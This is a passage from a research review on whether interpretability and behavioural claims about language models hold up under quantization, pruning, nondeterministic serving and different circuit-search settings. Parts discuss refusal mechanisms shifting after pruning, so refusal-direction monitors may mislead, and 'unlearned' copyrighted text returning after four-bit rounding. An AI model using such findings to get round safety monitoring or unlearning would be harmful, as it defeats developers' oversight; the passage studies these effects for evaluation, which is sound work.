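Xiao and colleagues chose which weights to protect by adapting a method for finding circuits. Attribution patching estimates a component's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs by the gradient of the loss. They apply the same idea to a weight w and its rounded value w_q:

score = |w| × |∂L/∂w| × |w_q − w|.

The last two factors estimate how much the loss L will change when w is rounded. With those factors alone, an important weight that happens to lie close to a grid value would score almost zero, and the first factor corrects for this. The highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35% of all weights, stay in 16 bits.

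The choice of which weights to keep in 16 bits matters a great deal. SPQR, an earlier method that also keeps selected weights in 16 bits, scored only 25.9% on MMLU at 2.14 bits. But this is indirect evidence about circuits, because Xiao and colleagues use "circuit" for any set of weights associated with performance on a task and don't test whether the protected weights form a mechanism. Their method also beat the strongest rival by 7.2 points on the humanities part of MMLU when they computed the weight scores from general web text, so some of the weights it finds must matter for tasks in general.

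Other attempts to use circuits as a guide have gone less well. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, quantized nine models to four bits, then raised one layer at a time to eight bits to see how much accuracy returned on 22 tasks. Activation patching had pointed to the first and last MLPs as the places where the answer was computed. Restoring precision in those two layers recovered at most 13% of the lost accuracy in six of the nine models. Recovering 75% typically required restoring about half of all layers.

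They also measured how much quantization changed the pattern of attention-head activity on each task. Tasks whose patterns changed more tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of 0.38), but the correlation fell to 0.05 after controlling for the model and the type of task. A large change in which heads are active is therefore poor evidence that rounding has damaged the computation, though changes in the size of the activity did predict damage. In the quantization experiment in *CircuitKIT*, protecting a circuit's components likewise had no clear advantage over treating all components alike.

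Hu and Ramachandran restored whole layers, while Xiao and colleagues protect single weights scattered through the network, so their results don't contradict each other. Hu and Ramachandran's results show that the part of a model that computes something can differ from the part that needs more precision.

Where quantization does the most damage seems to depend on how researchers measure it. Hu and Ramachandran agree with Zhou and colleagues that Llama is most vulnerable near the start, but the two groups disagree on Mistral and Qwen3-8B. In Mistral, Hu and Ramachandran found the last layer most worth restoring. In Qwen3-8B, they traced nearly all the loss to three early layers, while Zhou and colleagues saw a smooth decline. The two groups used different quantizers and tasks, so a claim such as "quantization breaks recall in the early layers" should name the quantizer and the task.

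### How a route can survive while features blur

The circuit and feature studies appear to disagree, probably mostly because of their methods. Zhou and colleagues found a recognisable pathway at four bits, whereas only about one in eight of the SAE features that Duan tracked in Gemma-2-2B survived INT4.

Duan used one step size for each output channel, while Zhou and colleagues used one for every 128 weights. Hu and Ramachandran measured the effect of this difference on a benchmark where Llama-3-8B scores 0.556 in FP16. Four-bit rounding scored 0.456 with one step size per row and 0.538 with one per 128 weights. Adding GPTQ's corrections raised the second score only to 0.539. Duan's four-bit models were therefore much more damaged than the four-bit models in the recall experiments.

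The patching experiments replace a whole vector of 4,096 numbers at once, so they show that the information at a certain token and layer matters, but not which features inside the vector carry it. Duan's test examines features one at a time, so the same vector could easily pass one test and fail the other.

The component experiments provide some evidence for this reading. When Zhou and colleagues quantized only Llama's query and key matrices, which direct attention, the model still got 89.7% of the failure facts right. When they quantized only the value matrices, which determine what information moves, it got 54.4%. In Llama and Mistral, four-bit rounding seems to preserve where information goes better than what it contains, but Qwen showed no such difference.

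A third measure has a very high noise floor, so it shows little about quantization in particular. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how far apart models place their representations of different emotions. The distances in FP16 and INT8 had a correlation of only 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 in Mistral 7B, although steering vectors barely moved under the same change of format in other experiments. But the emotion measure changed even more when the implementation details varied within FP16.

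If several features carry the same information and their errors are independent, a component that adds them up will average out some of the noise. With 25 equally strong features, the relative error of the sum is a fifth of each feature's relative error, so every feature could fail a strict test while the sum remained accurate. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for quantized models.

The little evidence available suggests that redundancy offers limited protection. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized the activations of three models to four bits, then restored some attention heads to their full-precision outputs. Restoring the 30 most important heads closed 59–74% of the gap on a task of looking up the value paired with a key in the prompt. When they restored the top 12 heads and the connections between them one at a time, at most 2 heads and none of the connections made a clear difference.

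In contrast to lookup, copying a repeated pattern depended on individual heads, with 7 to 11 of the top 12 mattering individually. Yet on Qwen3-4B, rounding activations to four bits barely affected copying accuracy (97.8% to 97.3%), while it cut lookup accuracy from 51.0% to 42.6%. Spreading a task over many heads protects it when a researcher removes one of them, but rounding disturbs them all at once. Lookup was also harder to begin with, so the difference may partly reflect the model's small margin for error on that task.

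The kinds of information that rounding removes may further reconcile the two levels. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding was six to eight times as likely to erase a fact that none of the other models in their comparison knew as one that all of them knew. Weak features also blur first. Widely known facts may rely on strong features and pathways that survive rounding, and the blurred features may matter mainly for rare facts.

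### Measuring the route and the features in one model

Researchers would have to measure both levels in the same quantized model to settle this. Gemma-2-2B is a good candidate because it has public SAEs and is small enough to search for circuits many times. The experiment would compare the FP16 model with three quantized versions (four-bit GPTQ, Duan's plain INT4 rounding and a two-bit version) on a task with both common and rare facts.

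They would first find the circuit in the FP16 model and test how well it reproduces the output of each quantized version. Then they would repeat the search on each version, with the same algorithm and with the search's own calculations in full precision. (*Low-bit* circuit searches, such as the one in *PAHQ* (2025), would add a second source of error.)

The overlap between circuits needs a baseline, because two searches on the same model can also find different circuits. In *CircuitKIT*, searches using different samples of the same data found circuits in Gemma-2-2B that overlapped by 0.81 for one task and 0.87 for another. Each circuit kept 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. Smaller circuits would overlap less by chance, which would make the test more demanding.

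The decisive step would be to patch individual features across precisions instead of whole vectors. For questions that the quantized model gets wrong, the researchers would restore only the circuit's blurred SAE features to their FP16 values. As a control, they would make a change of the same size along features that hadn't blurred.

If restoring the blurred features brings back the answers and the control doesn't, the features carried information the model needed, and the route looked intact despite the damage. If only restoring the whole vector brings back the answers, the loss is in something the SAE doesn't capture. If accuracy stays the same but the circuits found in the quantized and FP16 models differ more than the circuits from two FP16 searches differ from each other, the quantized model is reaching its answers by a partly different route. The explanation of the FP16 model would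 then be wrong about the deployed one, even though both output "Austin".

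## Whether claims about behaviour hold across number formats and servers

Claims such as "the model answers 'Austin'" or "the model refuses dangerous requests" should hold up better under a change of implementation than claims about circuits or features, because the numbers inside a model can shift considerably without changing which token it outputs. But even two identical requests to the same server can produce different answers.

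### Why the same request can get different answers

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

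All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct versions, so the rest must come from later differences among the other 992.

Thinking Machines dispute the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's many cores finish, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order. When they multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Operations that depend on which core finishes first are rare in training and absent when a language model generates text.

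The order of addition depends on the batch size. Suppose an attention kernel adds contributions from 1,000 earlier tokens. In a large batch, each core can compute the whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split the sum into four pieces of 250 and then add the four subtotals, which rounds differently. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows kernel code in which the batch size helps determine the number of pieces. Users can't see how many other requests the server is handling, so the variation looks random to them.

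Thinking Machines fixed this by writing kernels that always split a sum the same way. A sum over 1,000 tokens, for example, always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With similar changes to matrix multiplication and normalisation, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, although Thinking Machines had done little to optimise them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang serving library adopted the same approach.

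This fix works only if the device and software stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real deployments often mix serving software, custom kernels and types of GPU. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, other people's requests can also affect which subnetworks a token uses.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, each a particular combination of processor, core count and memory. The same model and image produced up to 26 different sets of probabilities. On CPUs, the results depended mainly on how many numbers the processor handled at once.

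On GPUs, results depended on which convolution algorithm the software picked. The software timed each algorithm once at the start of a session and used the fastest, so a brief delay could change its choice. One GPU produced four different results in 33 sessions with the same model and data. This is compatible with Thinking Machines' repeated matrix multiplication, which presumably used the same algorithm every time.

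These differences rarely changed the label. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, an image was labelled "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. To get different labels, the researchers had to search for an image on the boundary between two classes. That image was labelled "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "Coat" with 0.49999996 on the AMD processor.

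### How one token changes a long answer

Unlike an image classifier, which produces one label per image, a language model produces a sequence of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Khatri measured how often changing the batch size altered the tokens that the three models in the probe study generated at temperature zero.

| Format | First token differs | Tokens differ by the 20th |
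|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.1% of prompts | 25% |
| FP16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| FP32 | none | none |

If every token had the same chance of diverging, the BF16 figure would imply about 1.4% per token, and practically no two answers of 1,000 tokens would match. The Feynman answers matched for much longer. Khatri used short texts without the usual chat format, which probably left many continuations about equally likely. The rate of divergence therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt and model, and one experiment can't give a general figure.

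Inside Khatri's models, the rounding error typically grew by only about 1% from one layer to the next, far from the exponential growth in worst-case analyses. A tiny error matters when two tokens have almost equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the error reverses their order, the model continues from a different word, and the rest of the text can diverge.

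Average scores can hide these changes. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly on one server. On another, 40 of those answers become wrong and 38 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy falls only from 70.0% to 69.8%, although at least 78 answers have changed. Khatri found this pattern with probes, where changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

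However, the changes don't always cancel out. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses significantly. In reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, small differences in early tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

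The affected inputs are not always random. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved differently on a narrow subset of images, which compression consistently affected more than the rest. A test set with few such inputs would not reveal the problem.

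A claim about how often a model gives each answer is therefore much more robust than a claim about the exact text of one answer. For example, rounding could only switch a model's answer about Feynman's birthplace between "Queens" and "New York City" if the two were almost equally likely to come next. At a temperature of 1, each would then appear about equally often on any server. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly measures changes in token probabilities instead of changes in the text.

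### Refusal after quantization and pruning

Quantization can change a model much more than a different batch size does, and a compressed model that still refuses harmful requests may do so through different internal computations.

Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found such a direction in every compressed version of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B they tested. Interventions confirmed that refusal still depended on it.

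In the quantized models, the direction came from the same layer and token position as in the originals and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original direction. Chhabra and Khalili didn't report how often these quantized models refused, but they cite earlier studies in which quantized models lost almost no safety. Together, these results are the best evidence here that a behaviour and its mechanism can both survive quantization. They may not extend to four bits, since Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean eight bits for a 16-bit model.

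One pruned Llama-2 complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original, but its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the original one. The behaviour seems to have stayed the same while its mechanism changed. Monitoring the pruned model with the old direction could therefore give misleading readings, even though the model passed the behavioural test.

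The 0.35 similarity is weaker evidence of a changed mechanism than it appears. Chhabra and Khalili's procedure tests directions from many layers and token positions and keeps the most effective. It selected a different layer and token in this pruned model than in the original, so the low similarity partly reflects a comparison between two different places in the network. The original model might also have had a good refusal direction at the layer and token selected in the pruned model. Comparing the two models at the same layer and token would show how much the direction had changed.

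Compliance with plain requests was also a poor guide to compliance with harder ones. Another pruned Llama-2 complied with 17% of plain harmful requests too, but when the researchers added adversarial text, it complied with 24%, compared with 9% for the original. The similarity of the refusal direction didn't predict these results either. A third version had a similarity of 0.34, almost the same as the first, yet complied with 60% of plain requests. Some of those answers may have been nonsense, because the test counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance. With only 100 test requests, a difference of one percentage point doesn't rule out a real change of several points.

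### Truthfulness at four and two bits

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to judge statements such as "The city of [X] is in [Y]" as true or false. Four-bit quantization usually made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly in 16 bits, 96.8% with GPTQ and 95.1% with AWQ.

The one clear exception was Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in judging statements that join two claims with "and". It was 91.8% in 16 bits and 93.4% in four bits with GPTQ, but only 73.7% in four bits with AWQ.

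At two bits, the results also depended on model size. On simple statements, a two-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 97.2%, close to the original's 98.0%. On negated statements, one two-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.4%, about the level of guessing, down from the original's 93.2%, while another scored 92.0%.

Questions that invite popular misconceptions were harder. On one multiple-choice measure, Llama-3.1-8B chose the best answer 38.6% of the time in 16 bits, about 36% at four bits and about 31% at two bits. The drop at four bits is about 18 of 817 questions, so it could be partly due to chance.

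Fu and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations. Probes on the later layers were almost perfectly accurate for both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its four-bit version. They remained accurate when an instruction to lie made the model give false answers. Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models still "know" the truth.

The probe results are weaker evidence of a stable mechanism than the refusal results. They show that truth and falsehood remain distinguishable inside the four-bit model, but not that the model uses this information in the same way to choose its answer. Probe accuracy alone can't explain the answer, since it is nearly the same whether the model is answering truthfully or lying.

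In the paper's experiments, deceptive prompts destabilised answers at full precision, four bits and two bits. The paper also presents this susceptibility as a weakness of quantized models, but the experiments don't establish that quantization caused it.

### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular data, such as private information or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether the data stay forgotten after quantization. Models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83% at four bits.

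One of their tests measured how closely a model could reproduce passages from the Harry Potter novels. The table shows the results for one unlearning method, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

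The last row is a control showing that rounding doesn't help a model reproduce text it never learned. The four-bit unlearned model regained most of what the four-bit original could reproduce. On news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to plain rounding.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unlearning methods changing the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. In the earlier example of a channel whose largest weight is 0.31, suppose unlearning changes the weight of 0.137 to 0.139. At four bits, both values round to 0.133, which erases the change. At eight bits, they round to about 0.1367 and 0.1391, so the change survives.

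Rounding usually makes models worse at reproducing what they have learned, but here it clearly had the opposite effect. The claim "the model can't recite this book" was true in full precision and mostly false at four bits. Zhang and colleagues ask whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it, but their experiment doesn't fully answer that question for the full-precision model. Rounding brings the weights close to those of the model before unlearning, so the four-bit result mainly shows how small the unlearning changes were.

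The proposed remedy makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most relevant to the targeted data. With the same unlearning method, this reduced the four-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

The explanation should apply to any behaviour that developers add through small changes to the weights late in training. Refusal training may change the weights more, or change more of them, which could be why refusal survived in the quantized Llama models. But the two studies used different precisions, so comparing them doesn't show whether refusal survives quantization better than unlearning does.

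### A test on the deployed model

None of these studies tested a large commercial model as its provider runs it. Chhabra and Khalili used models with up to 8 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion, and Khatri's 2026 measurements covered models with 4 to 8 billion. Thinking Machines used a much larger model, but counted the answers to only one prompt. Anthropic's postmortem shows that implementation faults reach users, but it describes particular faults and doesn't measure how well behavioural claims transfer in general.

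The provider can best settle the question, since outsiders usually can't control the batch size or see which number format a server uses. It would run the same model in the set-up used for safety evaluations and in the one that serves users, with prompts including ordinary requests, adversarial ones and tests of behaviours that the developers trained last. It would sample each prompt many times at the temperature users get, and record how often the behaviour appears. To measure the noise floor, it would run the evaluation set-up twice with different batch sizes.

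The claim would carry over if the two set-ups differed by no more than the two evaluation runs did, both on average and on individual prompts. Even then, 3,000 varied prompts without a failure would show only that failures probably occur on fewer than one in 1,000 similar prompts. If the averages matched but the same prompts changed every time, the claim would fail for that kind of prompt, as Hooker and colleagues found for some images. If the only behaviours to change were those the developers trained last, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would probably apply well beyond unlearning. Developers would then have to repeat their safety evaluations on the quantized model before releasing it.

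## Whether the analyst's own tools and settings change the explanation

An explanation can change even when the model, its number format and its server all stay the same, because the analysis is also a program with its own inputs, settings and rounding. If a researcher finds different circuits in a model and its quantized copy, quantization may not be the reason, because two searches of the same model can also disagree, as they did for Gemma-2-2B in *CircuitKIT*.

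An automatic search treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two components if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that much circuit research uses, has 32,491 edges. The best-known search method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works as follows:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the information the task needs.
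2. Replace the signal along one edge with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how much the model's output changes, usually with the KL divergence.
4. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge. Then move on to the next one.

Each removal affects later measurements, so the result can depend on the order of the tests as well as on the prompts, the corruption and the threshold.

### What replaces the rest of the network

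Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by keeping the circuit and ablating everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. Suppose the task is to complete a sentence with the right name. If the ablated parts take their values from a similar sentence with other names, they still carry the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to supply which one. If the ablated parts are set to zero, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name should come next.

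Later measurements show that the effect can be large. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the sixth. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with resampled values, the circuits gave the right word 42–96% of the time, depending on the model. With average values the range was 14–68%, and with zeros the larger models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

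Researchers also have to decide which connections count as part of the circuit. If a search keeps 3 of a head's 40 outgoing edges, an edge-level test preserves only those 3, while a source-level test preserves all 40 because the head belongs to the circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test at the level of components. The difference was greatest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where they tested only the core of edges that every search condition had selected. The model gave the right word about 12% of the time in the edge-level test of this core and about 97% in the source-level test, so a source-level test can make a circuit look nearly complete when it is missing most of the connections it needs.

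Analysts face a similar choice about whether to hold normalisation fixed. Before a transformer computes its output scores, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), its size is 5, and the score for "Austin" is the first coordinate after division, which is 3/5, or 0.6. If we hold the size at 5, the head that wrote the 4 has no effect on the score, because it added nothing to the first coordinate. If we remove the head and recompute the size, the stream becomes (3, 0) and the score rises to 1. Both calculations are correct, but the claim that this head has no effect on the answer is true only under the first. In a network without normalisation, both would give the same result.

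### Rerunning the search on resampled prompts

ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it applies attribution patching (the change in a signal times the gradient) to every edge at once. But EAP can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the signal. Suppose the output equals the signal up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the signal is 4 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run, replacing the normal value with the corrupted one changes the output by 1. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant, EAP-IG (integrated gradients), averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. The gradient is 1 for a quarter of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is about 0.25. Multiplying that by 4 gives about 1, which matches the true effect.

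Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits from these methods vary. They mainly used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeating the whole search on each one. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new prompts from the same generators.

The table shows the results for bootstrap samples and for new prompts on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, completing a date with a later year, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Overlap is again the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit.

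| Task and model | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, new prompts | Overlap, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 11% | 0.67 | 3% | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 66% | 0.39 | 15% | 0.86 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.74 |
| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 8% | 1.00 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Verbs, Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 0.66 | 77% | 0.80 |

Across all models and tasks, the average overlap between bootstrap circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

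Some of these figures are weak evidence about mechanisms. On the verb task, the GPT-2 circuit had only one edge in nearly all the settings tried, so it could easily come out the same every time. Llama's circuits for the same task did not match the full model's output on about four prompts in five, so they don't explain the behaviour and their stability hardly matters.

It is also strange that bootstrap samples produced less stable circuits than entirely new prompts. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original dataset, which should make it somewhat noisier. That difference seems too small to raise the error on Llama's name task from 15% to 66%, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way. The overlap of 0.39 for that task is therefore weak evidence about how stable a well-run search would be.

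In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's effect exactly, without the gradient shortcut, for one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If removing an edge changed the output by 0.10 on average, the change on a given prompt would typically be between about 0.05 and 0.15. With EAP, which uses the shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The shortcut therefore adds noise, but much of the variation is real, because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others.

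The analyst's settings also changed the circuits a great deal. For the year task in an instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that differed in how they estimated edge effects, combined them across prompts and replaced activations. Six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 19–20%, but they contained between 10 and 28 edges. Combining effects by median instead of sum gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only 3 edges with the 28-edge reference circuit. The error alone gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

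The searches were fairly consistent in which region of the network they identified as important, but much less consistent in the exact edges. On GPT-2 small, 330 searches with many settings varied together selected only 464 different edges, about 1.4% of the network. One edge, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

### Circuits that differ but perform alike

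Makou and colleagues examined whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They sorted words by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, then built prompts for the same copying task from four frequency bands and from a control set that mixed the bands. They ran three circuit searches for each band and model, each with freshly sampled words. The searches produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

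| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable difference in every model. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. A researcher who compared only the lists of edges would miss this and could conclude that the model has a special circuit for copying rare words. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between edges and performance phantom specialization.

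The averages don't show one exception. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words, plus others. That is plausible, but it means the circuits aren't fully interchangeable, because the extra edges help with rare words even if they don't form a separate mechanism.

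Another of their arguments is weaker than it appears. They report that adding edges specific to one band improves accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on that band. But in every model, the improvement on a circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the shared core and the full circuit. So they probably added every edge outside the core, including many found in two, three or four bands, which we would expect to help in several bands. Edges unique to one band contributed almost nothing, which still counts against specialized circuits, but the 81–97% figure probably doesn't measure the effect of those edges alone.

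The best evidence comes from an experiment that didn't use the discovered circuits. Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, at the final word and at the layer where this worked best. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The success rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands. The models evidently store the word to be copied in the same form for rare and common words.

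A well-known explanation of copying involves two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads record, at each word, which word came before it. Induction heads use that record to find where the current sequence occurred earlier and copy the word that followed. In the Pythia circuits, 85–100% of this mechanism was in the core shared by all the bands. The edges found in only one band came disproportionately from heads that attend mostly to the first token or spread their attention thinly.

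The claim "previous-token heads feed induction heads" therefore holds up under a new search better than "these 2,000 edges are the copying circuit", which does not hold up. Describing the circuit by head roles leaves out the choice among interchangeable edges, which changes from run to run. This is consistent with the advice to test circuits edge by edge, because the test can use more detail than the claim. The edge-level test shows that a list of edges is incomplete, which the source-level test did not show.

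A coarse description can also leave out a real difference. The models settled on the right answer 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common words. A circuit doesn't show this because it lists connections, not how far along the computation is at each layer. It also doesn't show differences in position in the text, because Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge for all positions together. Two bands that used the same edge at different words would look identical.

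### Searching in eight bits

Rounding can enter the analysis even if nobody plans to deploy a quantized model. In the *PAHQ* (Per Attention Head Quantization) experiments, ACDC took 99 minutes to find one circuit in GPT-2 small, so an analyst might run the search in a smaller number format to save time. *PAHQ* first tests the effect of rounding everything to eight bits.

FP8 here is an eight-bit floating-point format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, so neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 10, and the edge under test adds 0.3 in the normal run and −0.2 in the corrupted one. The sums, 10.3 and 9.8, both round to 10. Replacing the normal signal with the corrupted one then changes nothing, so ACDC records no effect and discards the edge. In FP32 the two sums would differ by 0.5, and ACDC might keep the edge.

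Very small signals can also disappear before anyone adds them to anything. PAHQ gives the cutoff as 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, and ACDC's thresholds for a meaningful effect are often lower than that. (FP8 can store values down to about 0.002 with denormal numbers, so the true cutoff may be lower, but it is still above the 0.001 threshold in some of the experiments.)

The remedy, PAHQ, relies on ACDC testing one edge at a time. It keeps the attention head that the edge starts from in FP32, the other heads in FP8, and everything outside attention in BF16. It converts the heads' results to FP32 before combining them, so the small difference that the test depends on isn't rounded away. When the search moves to another edge, PAHQ switches a different head to FP32. It loads that head's FP32 weights during the low-precision calculations, which saves most of the waiting time.

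| Measure | ACDC in FP32 | ACDC in FP8 | PAHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with known circuit, names | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Match with known circuit, years | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Match with known circuit, code comments | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness, names | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness, years | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Faithfulness, code comments | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Time, GPT-2 on the name task | 99 min | 28 min | 21 min |
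| Memory, GPT-2 on the name task | 6.2 GB | 4.2 GB | 4.2 GB |

The first three rows give the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a search separates the edges of a previously established circuit from all the others. A perfect search scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Searching entirely in FP8 was about as good as guessing on two of the three tasks. PAHQ recovered most of the loss in about a fifth of the time the FP32 search took.

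These results show that an analyst can get a wrong explanation of an FP32 model just by rounding during the analysis. The implications for models that run in eight bits are less clear. If the deployed program did all its sums in FP8, the 0.3 in the example would vanish there too, and the edge would have no effect on that coordinate. But eight-bit deployments usually round the weights and add up the residual stream in a finer format, so an FP8 search would give a wrong explanation of them as well.

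PAHQ also tests each edge in a slightly different program, because the head that runs in high precision changes. This probably makes little difference on GPT-2 small, where the results were close to those in FP32. On larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the FP32 search needed too many computing resources to run, so there are no FP32 results to compare with PAHQ's. Even with the tested head in FP32, four-bit rounding was too coarse, cutting accuracy on the name task from 0.54 to 0.06.

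### The code and the dictionary

Software libraries for interpretability often reimplement a model so that researchers can read or replace its activations. A bug or a different default in such a library can change the result without changing the model. Makou and colleagues first tried the published ACDC code on Pythia, but its metrics collapsed in preliminary tests, a software failure that could have been mistaken for a finding about Pythia. They switched to AutoCircuit, a library from Miller and colleagues with its own version of ACDC. As a minimum check, a researcher can compare the library's output probabilities with those from the model's original code on the same prompts. This doesn't test the code that replaces activations, which needs its own check on a model whose circuit is already known.

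Feature-level explanations also depend on the SAE, whose dictionary of features changes with the random seed. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for Texas, while another that reconstructs the activations equally well has one feature for Texan cities and another for Texan politics. The claim that the model has a Texas feature would then depend on the seed. The claim that the activations at this layer distinguish Texas from other states would not, because a probe could check it without either SAE. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of SAE features vary as much as circuits made of heads and MLPs. They probably vary at least as much, because the features themselves change as well as the connections.

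### Noise in the estimate or a difference in the model

A defender of mechanistic explanations could reply that the variation must come from the method, because the model, and therefore its mechanism, was the same in every search. Two different readings from a poor thermometer don't show that the temperature changed. On this view, the solution is better estimators and more data.

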